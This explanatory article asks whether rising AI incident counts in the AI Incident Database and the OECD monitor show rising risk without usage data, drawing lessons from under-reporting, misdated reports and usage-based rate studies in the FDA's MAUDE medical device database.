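# Can AI incident counts measure risk without usage data? What the FDA's device reports show

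## What is an AI incident count, and what would make it a rate?

An AI incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a lawyer filing a brief that cites court cases a chatbot made up, and a scammer cloning a daughter's voice to get money from her mother. Several organisations collect such events in public databases, which journalists, researchers and governments use to judge how much harm AI is doing. The simplest figure from a database is its incident count, the unadjusted number of incidents it holds for a given period.

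AI incident counts are rising, which could mean that AI has become more dangerous to use, that more people are using it, or that newspapers are reporting more of what goes wrong. A count alone can't distinguish between these causes. The closest precedent is MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) public database of medical device reports. The FDA has long faced the same difficulty with MAUDE because it misses many events and has no data on how often people use the devices.

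### The two main databases and their totals

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an edited collection that draws mainly on news reports. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the work began in late 2018 because AI companies kept repeating their failures, while aviation and nuclear power systematically collect theirs. The database's home page describes its subject as "harms or near harms", so an accident averted at the last moment can qualify.

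Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, gives AIID's annual totals. AIID had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. It had 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. These totals are not final because editors keep adding older events to past years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,200 incidents on October 13, 2025, based on 5,300 separate reports. By late September 2026, incident numbers had reached 1697.

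The second database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Software scans the world's news every day, and language models sort what it finds. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, people's rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so.

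AIM's numbers are much larger. According to Stanford HAI, its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than AIID logged in all of 2025, and its six-month average was 326. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined around November 10, 2026, and about 19,660 in early December, an increase of roughly 29 entries a day.

Not all of those entries describe something that went wrong. The hazards listed for early December include a speech by the head of MI6 about future dangers, a cryptocurrency exchange's new security fund, and a fall in the price of bitcoin that appears twice. The grand total is therefore not a count of harms, which is a problem even before anyone tries to calculate a rate.

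### How people read the growth

Some respectable publications treat a rise in incidents as a rise in danger, or come close to doing so. Booth (2026) opens a TIME article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, by saying that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer over the past year. As evidence, Booth reports that AIID reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. The article also quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, who says the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. A United Nations University (UNU) page places the increase from 233 to 362 under a heading about trust failing to keep pace with AI's abilities.

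Abraham and colleagues report that in early 2026 AIID published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The Guardian had presented an informal post as a study, and Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign of how badly the public wants such declarations.

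McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations and corporations among those who rely on the data. His June post calls the database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". But he also co-wrote the paper by Abraham and colleagues, which argues that incident databases cannot measure risk without further data. The two statements are compatible only if "measure" has a looser meaning in the first than in the second.

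Other figures for the same period are less alarming. According to the OECD's live page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while an OECD presentation on the monitor describes the share as stable and the absolute number as rising. Stanford HAI also reports a survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey, in which 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, though among those organisations the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Both figures improve on a bare count because they have a denominator, but the first divides by news coverage and the second by the number of organisations. If newspapers print twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, incidents shrink as a share of AI news even though AI is no safer.

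### Risk, exposure and reporting

Abraham and colleagues define risk as a joint measure of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. An incident count is a poor guide to severity because every entry adds one to the total, however serious the harm. AIID has an entry for a name-reading system that skipped and garbled graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony, another for Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and others for suicides. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that some entries cover hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. Analysts can partly correct for this by grading the severity of each entry and estimating how many harms it covers. Likelihood is harder to estimate because it requires information that the database doesn't contain.

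To say how likely a harm is, an analyst needs to know how many chances it had to happen. Mengesha and colleagues call this exposure and define it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Exposure might be measured in miles driven for cars, procedures performed for surgery, or conversations held for a chatbot. When an analyst divides a count by an exposure figure, that figure is the denominator. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, such as two harms per million conversations.

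The count also depends on the reporting probability, the chance that a harm ends up in the database once it has occurred. This probability is almost always below one, which is called under-reporting, and it can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly post on the AIID blog, Atherton (2026) logged 109 new entries for February to April 2026 and 148 for the next three months. At least fifteen of the 148 concern Kosovo, where Atherton had decided to work backward through the local press. This search made those events more likely to enter the database but had no effect on whether they happened. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

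These quantities fit together in one line:

expected count = harm rate × exposure × reporting probability

Multiplying the harm rate by exposure gives the expected number of harms, and multiplying that by the reporting probability gives the expected number of incidents in the database. The actual count will vary around this number by chance. If incidents arise independently, a yearly count of 362 will vary by about 5% through chance alone, while a count of ten will vary by about a third, so counts in small categories can jump even when harm rate, exposure and reporting probability stay the same.

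The line holds for one kind of harm at a time, if each recorded harm produces one entry and the entries are true. A database total combines many kinds of harm, and it can rise because use shifts from safer systems to riskier ones, even if no system gets worse. The mix of incidents in AIID has shifted. Booth reports that since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving driverless cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025 while the overall total rose.

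### One doubling, opposite meanings

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold one billion conversations with a chatbot in a year and that two in every million end in some defined harm. That makes 2,000 harms. If the database records one in twenty of them, it holds 100 incidents.

The next year the count doubles to 200. Use has tripled, to three billion conversations, and newspapers have taken up the subject, so the reporting probability has risen by half, from 5% to 7.5%. Dividing 200 by 7.5% gives about 2,667 harms, and spreading those over three billion conversations gives 0.89 per million. The starting figures are not even necessary, since the growth factors alone give the answer:

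change in harm rate = 2 ÷ (3 × 1.5) = 0.44

The incident count has doubled, but the rate of harm per conversation has fallen to 44% of its old value. The number of harms has still risen by a third, from 2,000 to 2,667, and a health department planning its services would care more about that rise than about the rate.

If use grows by a fifth instead of tripling, and everything else stays the same, the same doubling of the count gives 2 ÷ (1.2 × 1.5) = 1.11, a harm rate 11% higher than before. The table adds a case in which use triples but the reporting probability halves, perhaps because editors lost their funding or reporters lost interest.

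| What changed over the year | Incident count | Harms that occurred | Harms per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use triples, reporting probability rises by half | 100 → 200 | 2,000 → 2,667 | 2.0 → 0.89 |
| Use grows by a fifth, reporting probability rises by half | 100 → 200 | 2,000 → 2,667 | 2.0 → 2.22 |
| Use triples, reporting probability halves | 100 → 200 | 2,000 → 8,000 | 2.0 → 2.67 |

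Every row looks the same to someone who sees only the database. The last row also shows that usage data alone would not be enough. An analyst who knew that use had tripled and assumed that the reporting rate had stayed the same would conclude that the harm rate had fallen by a third, when it had risen by a third.

If the reporting probability stays the same from one year to the next, it cancels out when the years are compared. An analyst can then follow the trend in the harm rate without knowing whether the database captures one harm in twenty or one in a thousand. This is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values, which suffer more from reporting bias. But the comparison works only if the bias is stable, and Atherton's remarks about media scrutiny suggest that for AI it has not been.

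The harm rate has risen only if the count grew faster than exposure and reporting probability combined. AIID's count grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. If the reporting probability stayed the same, growth in AI use above 55% would mean the harm rate fell. If the reporting probability rose by a fifth, growth in use above about 30% would mean the same. These calculations treat AI use as a single quantity, which it is not, but they suggest how hard it is to tell with confidence from the increase in the count alone whether the harm rate rose or fell.

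Researchers agree on this but differ over what to do about it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count without a denominator is "uninterpretable" because a doubling could come from more frequent failures, better reporting, better detection or wider deployment, and the data do not show which. Mengesha and colleagues agree about the problem but think analysts can estimate exposure from partial sources well enough to say whether a harm is growing faster than use, and should abstain where they cannot. Abraham and colleagues take a position between these two, holding that exact likelihoods cannot be determined under present reporting regimes but that experts who know a technology can still judge whether a harm is rare, expanding or endemic.

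The FDA's record is relevant to this disagreement because device reports have the same two gaps, and researchers have tried to fill them. If those attempts failed even in medicine, where hospitals keep records of nearly everything they do, similar attempts would be unlikely to work for chatbots. If some succeeded, we need to know what they required. The question is whether the FDA's experience shows that incident counts cannot measure AI risk, or only that they cannot do so alone.

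## What does the FDA's device database record, and why can it not give rates?

Suppose a surgical stapler, which cuts tissue and seals the cut, jams during an operation and the patient bleeds. The hospital's duty to report depends on how the patient fares. If the patient dies and the stapler may have contributed, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the stapler. If the surgeon stitches the wound by hand and the patient recovers well, the hospital doesn't have to report the malfunction.

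The table gives the duties of each kind of reporter, as the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* lists them.

| Reporter | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer |
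| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty |
| Doctor, patient or other member of the public | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The duty to report begins once reporters have information that reasonably suggests the device may have caused or contributed to the harm, even if they cannot prove it was at fault. A manufacturer then has 30 days to file, or five working days for certain high-risk events (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). The reporter chooses an event type (usually death, injury or malfunction), picks codes for what went wrong with the device and the patient, and describes the event in writing. The FDA removes trade secrets and personal details and adds the reports to MAUDE once a month.

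The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year. Schneider writes that more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from the manufacturers of the devices in question. The yearly files in the FDA's *MDR Data Files* held 99,770 device records for 2005, 862,910 for 2015 and 2,888,001 for 2025. The number of records fell by about a fifth between 2022 and 2023, but we can't tell from the totals whether devices failed less often or companies changed how they filed.

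MAUDE can also hold several records of one event. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same jammed stapler, it holds four. Most records involve no death or injury. Of the 4.4 million manufacturer reports in a study described below, 65% were of malfunctions, 35% of injuries and 0.3% of deaths. In the November 25, 2026 update of the FDA's public data feed, the most common device problems are wrong readings and implants that fail to bond with bone.

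### What the FDA says about rates

The FDA does not leave the use of these numbers to the reader's judgement. Its guide to the database, FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, rules out using the reports to evaluate how often adverse events happen, to track whether they are becoming more frequent, or to compare one device with another. It gives four reasons:

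- under-reporting of events
- inaccuracies in the reports
- no verification that the device caused the event
- no information on how often people use the device

MAUDE is a passive surveillance system, meaning that the FDA waits for others to send in reports. Under-reporting, inaccuracy and unverified causes make the count, which is the numerator of a rate, unreliable. MAUDE also lacks the usage figures needed for the denominator, and adding them would not correct the count.

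The FDA's guide states that no one can determine how common an event is from the reporting system "alone". Researchers can still combine the reports with a usage figure from another source, as some have done. Whether the resulting rate is meaningful depends on how flawed the count of reports is.

### How many events never arrive

No one knows what share of device problems goes unreported. Fortune (2017) noted that neither the FDA nor the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, could give a figure.

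Estimates from elsewhere suggest that a large share of adverse events involving devices go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across such an event, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and the surveys count people rather than events, so a nurse who saw ten failures and reported one counts as someone who reports. *Post-marketing surveillance in the published medical and grey literature* lists reasons for not reporting, including that staff may not connect the harm to a device, may not know the reporting system exists, may have no duty to use it, or may fear being sued.

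Craig and colleagues estimated that only about 0.5% of device adverse events in Australia reach the authorities. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* applies this estimate to Germany, where official reports linked about 17 deaths a year to device incidents. Dividing by 0.5% gives more than 3,000 deaths a year. According to the paper, this is probably too high, because people report deaths more readily than lesser harms. Correcting any count with a single multiplier has the same problem, since the reporting probability differs between deaths and malfunctions and very likely between devices.

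### The reports that the public could not see

The FDA received reports of some events that did not appear in the public count. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* describes how Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was helping to remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar failures and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

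The explanation was alternative summary reporting, a programme that ran from 1997 to June 2019. It let manufacturers of certain devices with well-known problems send the FDA a periodic spreadsheet instead of individual reports. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped set it up, told KFF Health News that about 15 staff had been reading thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical. With few exceptions, manufacturers still had to report deaths individually. The spreadsheets did not fit MAUDE's format, and the FDA did not publish them.

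At least 1.1 million incidents went into this hidden repository from 2016 on. For surgical staplers in 2016, MAUDE showed 84 injuries and malfunctions, while the spreadsheets held nearly 10,000 malfunctions. The public therefore saw fewer than 1% of the stapler reports the FDA had that year.

The exemption also distorted comparisons between companies. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used it for stapler reports until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it had not. A hospital using public reports to choose between the two would have compared a nearly empty file for Medtronic with a full one for Ethicon. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could print out the public reports and ignore the rest.

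The public count of malfunctions and injuries from Medtronic's surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after the company lost its exemption. If hospitals used about as many staples as before and the staples failed about as often, the entire rise came from a change in where Medtronic filed its reports. An analyst who had perfect sales figures but didn't know about the exemption would have concluded that the staples had become eleven times as dangerous.

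Another exemption let companies bundle injuries alleged in lawsuits into a single report. A report on pelvic mesh, a fabric-like implant that supports the pelvic organs, could come with a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 injuries and still count as one report.

The FDA ended alternative summary reporting in 2019 and released more than six million of the old records. These records remain in separate files. Adding them to MAUDE's totals counts some events twice, because from 2017 manufacturers also had to file a public companion report.

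A BMJ study described by Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, found that the FDA had continued to allow summary reporting through exemptions that it never made public. Manufacturers had wrongly stated in 11% of the summary reports that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. That is few compared with two million reports a year, but it could badly distort the count for any one device if the errors are concentrated in that device's reports.

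### Deaths in the wrong category, and reports in the wrong month

The reports that do arrive also contain errors, including about whether the patient died. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*, Lalani and colleagues (2021) looked for deaths that reporters had filed as something else, using software to search the written descriptions for signs that the patient had died. About 17% of the events that ended in death were filed in other categories, such as injury or malfunction, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Reporting of death in US Food and Drug Administration medical device adverse*. Some accounts quote 23%, but that figure comes from a sample of 1,000 reports, and the 17% is the better guide to deaths as a whole.

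An FDA spokesperson disputed the method, ICIJ reports, saying that a word like "death" in a report does not automatically make the event a death. *Safety reporting of Essure medical device* (Zou, Davis and colleagues, 2023) gives this objection some support. It found 5,558 uses of "death" and related words in 4,994 reports on the contraceptive implant Essure, mostly in statements that no death had occurred or that the device had not caused one. Only ten of the reports described a death.

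But part of the dispute is about the reporting rule, not the software. Under the FDA's guide, an event is classified as a death only if the reporter believes that the device caused or may have contributed to the death. Lalani and colleagues point out that the FDA also requires a death report when the cause is unknown. A manufacturer that is unsure why a patient died can follow the first rule and report an injury, while a researcher who applies the second will call the same report misclassified. The number of deaths in MAUDE therefore depends partly on which rule manufacturers choose to follow.

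Dates are unreliable too. Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied 4,432,548 initial reports that manufacturers sent between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the day a company said it had learned of each event with the day the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
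|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release opens with the claim that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, which is true only if every report without a usable date was late. About 600,000 are known to have been late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

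Late reports distort a total less than missing ones because they eventually arrive, but they do distort the trend. Schneider describes one glucose monitor whose on-time reports came in steadily, while its late reports all appeared in the month of its recall. That device accounted for roughly 42,000 late reports, or 7% of all late reports. A monthly chart would show a sudden jump in failures, although the company had learned of them earlier.

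Late reports are also unevenly distributed. Three manufacturers (Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply) produced 54.8% of them. Becton Dickinson attributed its late reports to a review of two million old service records, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2025). As with the AI Incident Database's search of the Kosovo press, a more thorough search of the past raised the count. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, against 6.9% for low-risk ones, so recent counts are least complete for high-risk devices.

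### Whether the device was to blame

A patient with a heart implant may die of something unrelated to the implant, and a surgeon may blame a stapler for harm caused by a mistake in handling it. Someone usually has to examine the device to find out whether it caused the harm. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019. Sometimes they cannot evaluate it because it is gone. In one case that KFF Health News describes, a woman bled to death during liver surgery and her surgeon testified that the stapler had malfunctioned, but court records show that the stapler was thrown away afterwards.

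This error adds harms that devices did not cause, while under-reporting leaves out harms that they did, and the two do not cancel out predictably. Reports sent on suspicion are still useful as a warning system, since waiting for proof would delay the warnings, but they make the count depend on what people suspect as well as on what harm occurred.

### When publicity produces the reports

Publicity, lawsuits or warnings can increase the number of reports even when harm has not increased. This is called stimulated reporting. The FDA acknowledges in *MDR Data Files* that the number of reported events can change after a public communication or media coverage about a technology, or when a company changes how it reports, even if the true rate stays the same.

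Essure shows how this can happen and how hard it is to prove. The device, made by Bayer, is a pair of metal coils that a doctor places in a woman's fallopian tubes to block them permanently. The FDA required a prominent warning on the device in 2016, and Bayer stopped selling it in the United States at the end of 2018, saying that demand had fallen sharply. Zou and colleagues found that MAUDE received 4,994 reports on Essure in the first ten months of 2018, 90% of them from Bayer. Six of the ten reports involving deaths originated with lawyers. In a random sample of 500 reports, only 199 gave the date of the event, so an analyst could not tell how many of the injuries had happened in 2018 and how many were years old.

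Falling sales do not show that publicity explained the thousands of reports, because an implant stays in the body and can still cause harm after sales fall. Doctors had carried out more than 750,000 Essure procedures worldwide by 2013. The harms were also serious, as 71% of the patients in the sample had had the coils surgically removed. Warnings and lawsuits probably raised the chance that an old injury entered MAUDE, but the study does not estimate by how much. It also could not calculate a rate, because the number of women using the device was unknown.

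The da Vinci surgical robot is a clearer case of old harms being recorded late. KFF Health News reports that around 2013 the FDA allowed the robot's maker to file a single report covering about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some of which dated back to 2004. An analyst could count that report as one event or as 1,400 events in the same month, but either count would misdate the injuries.

*An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*, a study of adjustable spinal rods, found that 132 of the 319 reports on the rods in 2020 came in April. Safety notices had gone out in February and April, but the pandemic had also just begun, and the study leaves the cause of the spike open.

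### The missing denominator

Even a perfect set of reports would not contain a rate, because the reports don't record how many devices the manufacturer sold or how many operations went well. The form has fields for the patient's age, the device's lot number, the year a surgeon implanted it and whether an outside firm had serviced it. The "Usage of Device" field records only whether the device was new or reused.

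The FDA could not get a denominator by adding a field to the report form. A denominator must count every use, including those in which nothing failed, and no one files reports about those. The right unit also depends on the device. It might be operations or individual firings for a stapler, days of wear for a glucose monitor, and the years that women spent with the coils inside them for Essure. Someone would have to collect these figures separately and match them to the right model and period.

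Researchers who work with MAUDE often calculate a different fraction, the share of a device's reports that describe each type of event. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, does this for each catheter. It states that these shares are not rates per procedure, because MAUDE does not capture the number of procedures. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents*, a study of heat-therapy and similar products, lists the same limitation. If deaths make up 2% of one catheter's reports and 1% of another's, the first may be deadlier, or its maker may report fewer minor faults.

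### What changes with AEMS

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports on everything the agency regulates, from vaccines to pet food. AEMS is meant to replace seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run. MAUDE was due to move by the end of May.

The FDA seems to have missed that deadline. Chen (2026), a device consultant, wrote in the guide *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* that MAUDE had been replaced on June 4. In July, however, the FDA's own *MDR Data Files* still described the transfer as upcoming, and The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) described MAUDE as a working database with monthly updates. The FDA's data feed was still publishing device reports in late November, but this does not show whether the agency has finished the move.

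The FDA plans to publish reports in AEMS in real time. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized*, if the tools already available for drugs carry over to devices, users will be able to sort reports, chart them automatically, compare products and search back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's search covers ten years. The law firm also notes that the duty to report has not changed, and it expects more people to misread the data.

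The FDA's announcement adds no figures on device use. On its page for the new system, AEMS, the FDA warns that "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports", leaving out the word "alone" that it used before. AEMS will make it much easier to chart two devices side by side, a comparison the FDA has long told people not to make with these reports.

It could also remove the useful written descriptions of events that MAUDE publishes. For drugs, the FDA usually releases such descriptions only on request. Madris Kinard, who runs a company that analyses device reports, told MedTech Dive that keeping the descriptions is critical to understanding an event. Lalani and colleagues found the misfiled deaths by searching them.

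## What happened when researchers divided device reports by device use?

MAUDE has no figures on device use, so researchers who want a rate have to find them elsewhere. Often only the manufacturer knows how many devices it sold or how many operations surgeons performed with them. Several teams have obtained or estimated such figures. Dividing by use made an alarming rise in reports about surgical robots look much less alarming. The same calculation for implantable defibrillators made one type look about 17 times worse than another, although randomised trials found a far smaller difference.

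### Surgical robots

In robotic surgery, a surgeon at a console steers instruments that a machine holds inside the patient's body. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) used software to find reports on these robots among 2.9 million MAUDE records posted between 2000 and 2013. They found 10,624 events, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports.

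The yearly number of reports rose about 32-fold from 2006 to 2013. In 2013 alone, the FDA received reports of 58 deaths, 938 injuries and 4,124 malfunctions, together nearly half of the total for all 14 years. Anyone who followed only the count would have thought the robots were becoming much more dangerous.

But the number of robotic procedures in the United States also rose 10-fold over the same years, and surgeons performed about 1.75 million in all. When Alemzadeh and colleagues divided injuries and deaths by procedures, the rate stayed roughly level from 2007 on, at an average of 83.4 per 100,000 procedures (95% confidence interval 74.2 to 92.7).

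This result also depended on dating the events correctly. The 32-fold rise is based on the year the FDA received each report, while the rates are based on the year each event took place. In 2013, the FDA received reports of 996 injuries and deaths. At a rate of 83 per 100,000 procedures, it would take about 1.2 million procedures to produce that many, more than two-thirds of all the procedures in the study, so many of the reports must have described operations from earlier years. Dividing the harms reported in 2013 by the procedures performed that year would have made the rate jump, largely because of late reports.

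The procedure figures came from the robot's manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical. The researchers took the figures for 2010 to 2013 from its annual reports and got those for 2004 to 2009 by measuring the bars on graphs in its investor presentations. They used the largest number where two sources disagreed or only a worldwide total was available.

Alemzadeh and colleagues deliberately chose the largest number as their denominator, because a denominator that is too big makes the rate too low. MAUDE also misses events, which lowers the rate further, so they call their rates lower bounds. Studies from individual hospitals suggest that the true rates are much higher. Those hospitals reported malfunctions in 3% of robotic procedures on average, compared with 0.46% in the MAUDE analysis. The lowest complication rate in earlier studies of robotic surgery was 2%, compared with 0.08% for injuries and deaths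 in MAUDE. Some of that gap is expected, because surgery causes many complications that are unrelated to the robot and that no one would report as a device problem.

But a lower bound for each year doesn't establish the trend. If reporting improved while the robots became safer, the reported rate could stay level even as the true rate fell. The most recent years may also look better than they were, because some reports for those years had not yet arrived. Alemzadeh and colleagues assumed that few injuries and deaths go unreported, since manufacturers must report them, but acknowledged that reporting practices may have changed over the years.

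KFF Health News described one report that bundled about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits against the robot's maker. The study counted 1,391 injuries in total. If the alleged injuries were real and not already in that total, counting them individually would roughly double it, and the trend would depend on the years they belonged to.

#### Why reported malfunctions rose faster than use

Reports of all kinds, most of them malfunctions, rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 procedures in 2004 to 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. The robots may have broken more often, but Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest two other causes. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported problems, mostly breaks in the cables that move the instruments, and reports of broken instruments rose suddenly after the middle of that year. In early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about the safety of robotic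 surgery, which probably prompted more people to report.

Injuries and deaths per procedure did not rise along with malfunctions, which fits a change in reporting better than a sudden drop in the robots' reliability. But the robots could still have become less reliable, because an instrument can break without hurting anyone. In nearly 11% of the malfunction reports, for example, staff had noticed the fault before the operation began.

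#### Which operations looked dangerous

Dividing by the number of procedures also reversed a comparison between types of surgery. Gynaecology and urology produced far more reports than heart, chest, head and neck surgery, but fewer per procedure, because they accounted for 86% of robotic procedures. The table gives the figures that Alemzadeh and colleagues calculated for 2007 to 2013.

| | Gynaecology, urology and general surgery | Heart, chest, head and neck surgery |
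|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 1,661,891 | 74,709 |
| Deaths reported | 94 | 39 |
| Deaths per 100,000 procedures | 5.7 | 52.2 |
| Injuries reported | 1,188 | 68 |
| Injuries per 100,000 procedures | 71.5 | 91.0 |

The common operations had more than twice as many reported deaths as the rarer ones, but their rate of reported deaths per operation was about a ninth as high. The number of rarer operations is a weak estimate, though, because the manufacturer did not publish it and the researchers had to subtract the other specialties from the total. They also had to assume that under-reporting was similar in both groups.

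Heart and chest operations are riskier than abdominal ones by any method, so the ninefold difference doesn't show that the robot was more dangerous in the chest. In the death reports that the researchers read by hand, half of the deaths were attributed to the inherent risks of surgery. Measuring the risk added by the robot would require comparing these patients with similar patients who had the same operations without it.

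### When researchers have to guess how many devices are in use

The makers of most devices do not publish even a graph. The manufacturer of the spinal rods whose reports peaked in April 2020 did not make available the number of children who had received them, according to *An Analysis of the Food and Drug Administration Manufacturer and User Facility*. The researchers had one published figure, 3,000 patients worldwide by May 2019, from a London centre that examines removed implants. They estimated that another 3,000 children could have received rods by late 2023. On that estimate, the 1,016 reports they had collected would equal about one for every six children.

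Half of that denominator is a guess about how many children received rods after May 2019. If 1,000 did, the ratio would be about one in four, and if 6,000 did, about one in nine. The researchers checked their estimate against the 3,502 rods of one model that the manufacturer recalled in 2020, and thought the total was plausible. They declined to estimate how many children received rods in each year, so they could not say whether the rate of problems was rising. The ratio also does not mean that one child in six had a problem, because most children have two rods and the search for duplicates may have missed separate reports on the same child.

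Asking the manufacturer for usage figures can work better. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use* (Masoomi, Lancaster and colleagues, 2019) examined small screw-like anchors that hold a graft against the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. The manufacturer, Medtronic, told the researchers that doctors had used about 7,000 systems in the United States. The researchers counted 85 adverse events in MAUDE up to August 2017, a rate of 1.2%.

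Medtronic also said that the share of aortic graft procedures using the anchors had risen from 2.1% in 2014 to 4.2% in 2017. Masoomi and colleagues therefore warned that the growing number of reports did not necessarily mean a growing rate of harm. They could not calculate yearly rates because they lacked exact figures for each year's use and because reports reached the FDA an average of 238 days after the event.

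The 1.2% rate depends as much on what the researchers counted as on Medtronic's estimate. They left out 123 reports of leaks around the graft that persisted or came back, because they considered these failed treatments rather than adverse events. Including them would have raised the rate to about 3%. The researchers also excluded all 27 reported deaths after judging that the cause was unknown, unrelated or due to the wider operation. These decisions may be reasonable, but a better sales figure would not have helped the researchers make them.

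### Two defibrillators from one company

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it if it develops a dangerous rhythm. The older, transvenous type has a wire that runs through a vein into the heart. The subcutaneous type has its wire under the skin, outside the ribcage, which avoids some complications but makes the heart's signals harder to read. Either type can deliver a shock when there is no dangerous rhythm, which is called an inappropriate shock. These shocks are painful and can sometimes trigger a dangerous rhythm.

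Hauser and colleagues compared MAUDE reports of inappropriate shocks from Boston Scientific's subcutaneous and transvenous defibrillators over four recent years. They found that reported shocks came to 3.5% of the subcutaneous devices distributed and 0.2% of the transvenous ones, according to *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us about subcutaneous*, a published reply by Monkhouse, Lambiase and Ahsan (2025).

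Of the reports that Monkhouse and colleagues examined, about 5,362 concerned the subcutaneous device and 781 the transvenous one, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Dividing by the number of devices distributed raised the ratio to about 17 to 1, because the company had distributed far more transvenous devices. An analyst who treated reports per device as a measure of risk would have told patients to avoid the subcutaneous type.

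#### What the trials found

PRAETORIAN, an international trial, assigned patients to one type or the other at random and had a committee examine the recorded heart signals whenever a device gave treatment. No one had to decide whether a shock was worth reporting to the FDA. Olde Nordkamp, Pepplinkhuizen and colleagues (2024), in *Inappropriate Therapy and Shock Rates Between the Subcutaneous and Transvenous Implantable Cardiac*, give the trial's results for 849 patients, whom the investigators followed for a median of 49 months:

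- 41 of 426 patients with a subcutaneous device had an inappropriate shock, an estimated 9.7% over four years
- 29 of 423 patients with a transvenous device had one, an estimated 7.3% over four years

The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups had a first shock, was 1.43 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 2.3). The trial's result is therefore consistent with equal rates or a doubling. Monkhouse and colleagues describe the rates as comparable and conclude that transvenous shocks are heavily under-reported in MAUDE. One of those colleagues, Lambiase, was also a PRAETORIAN investigator.

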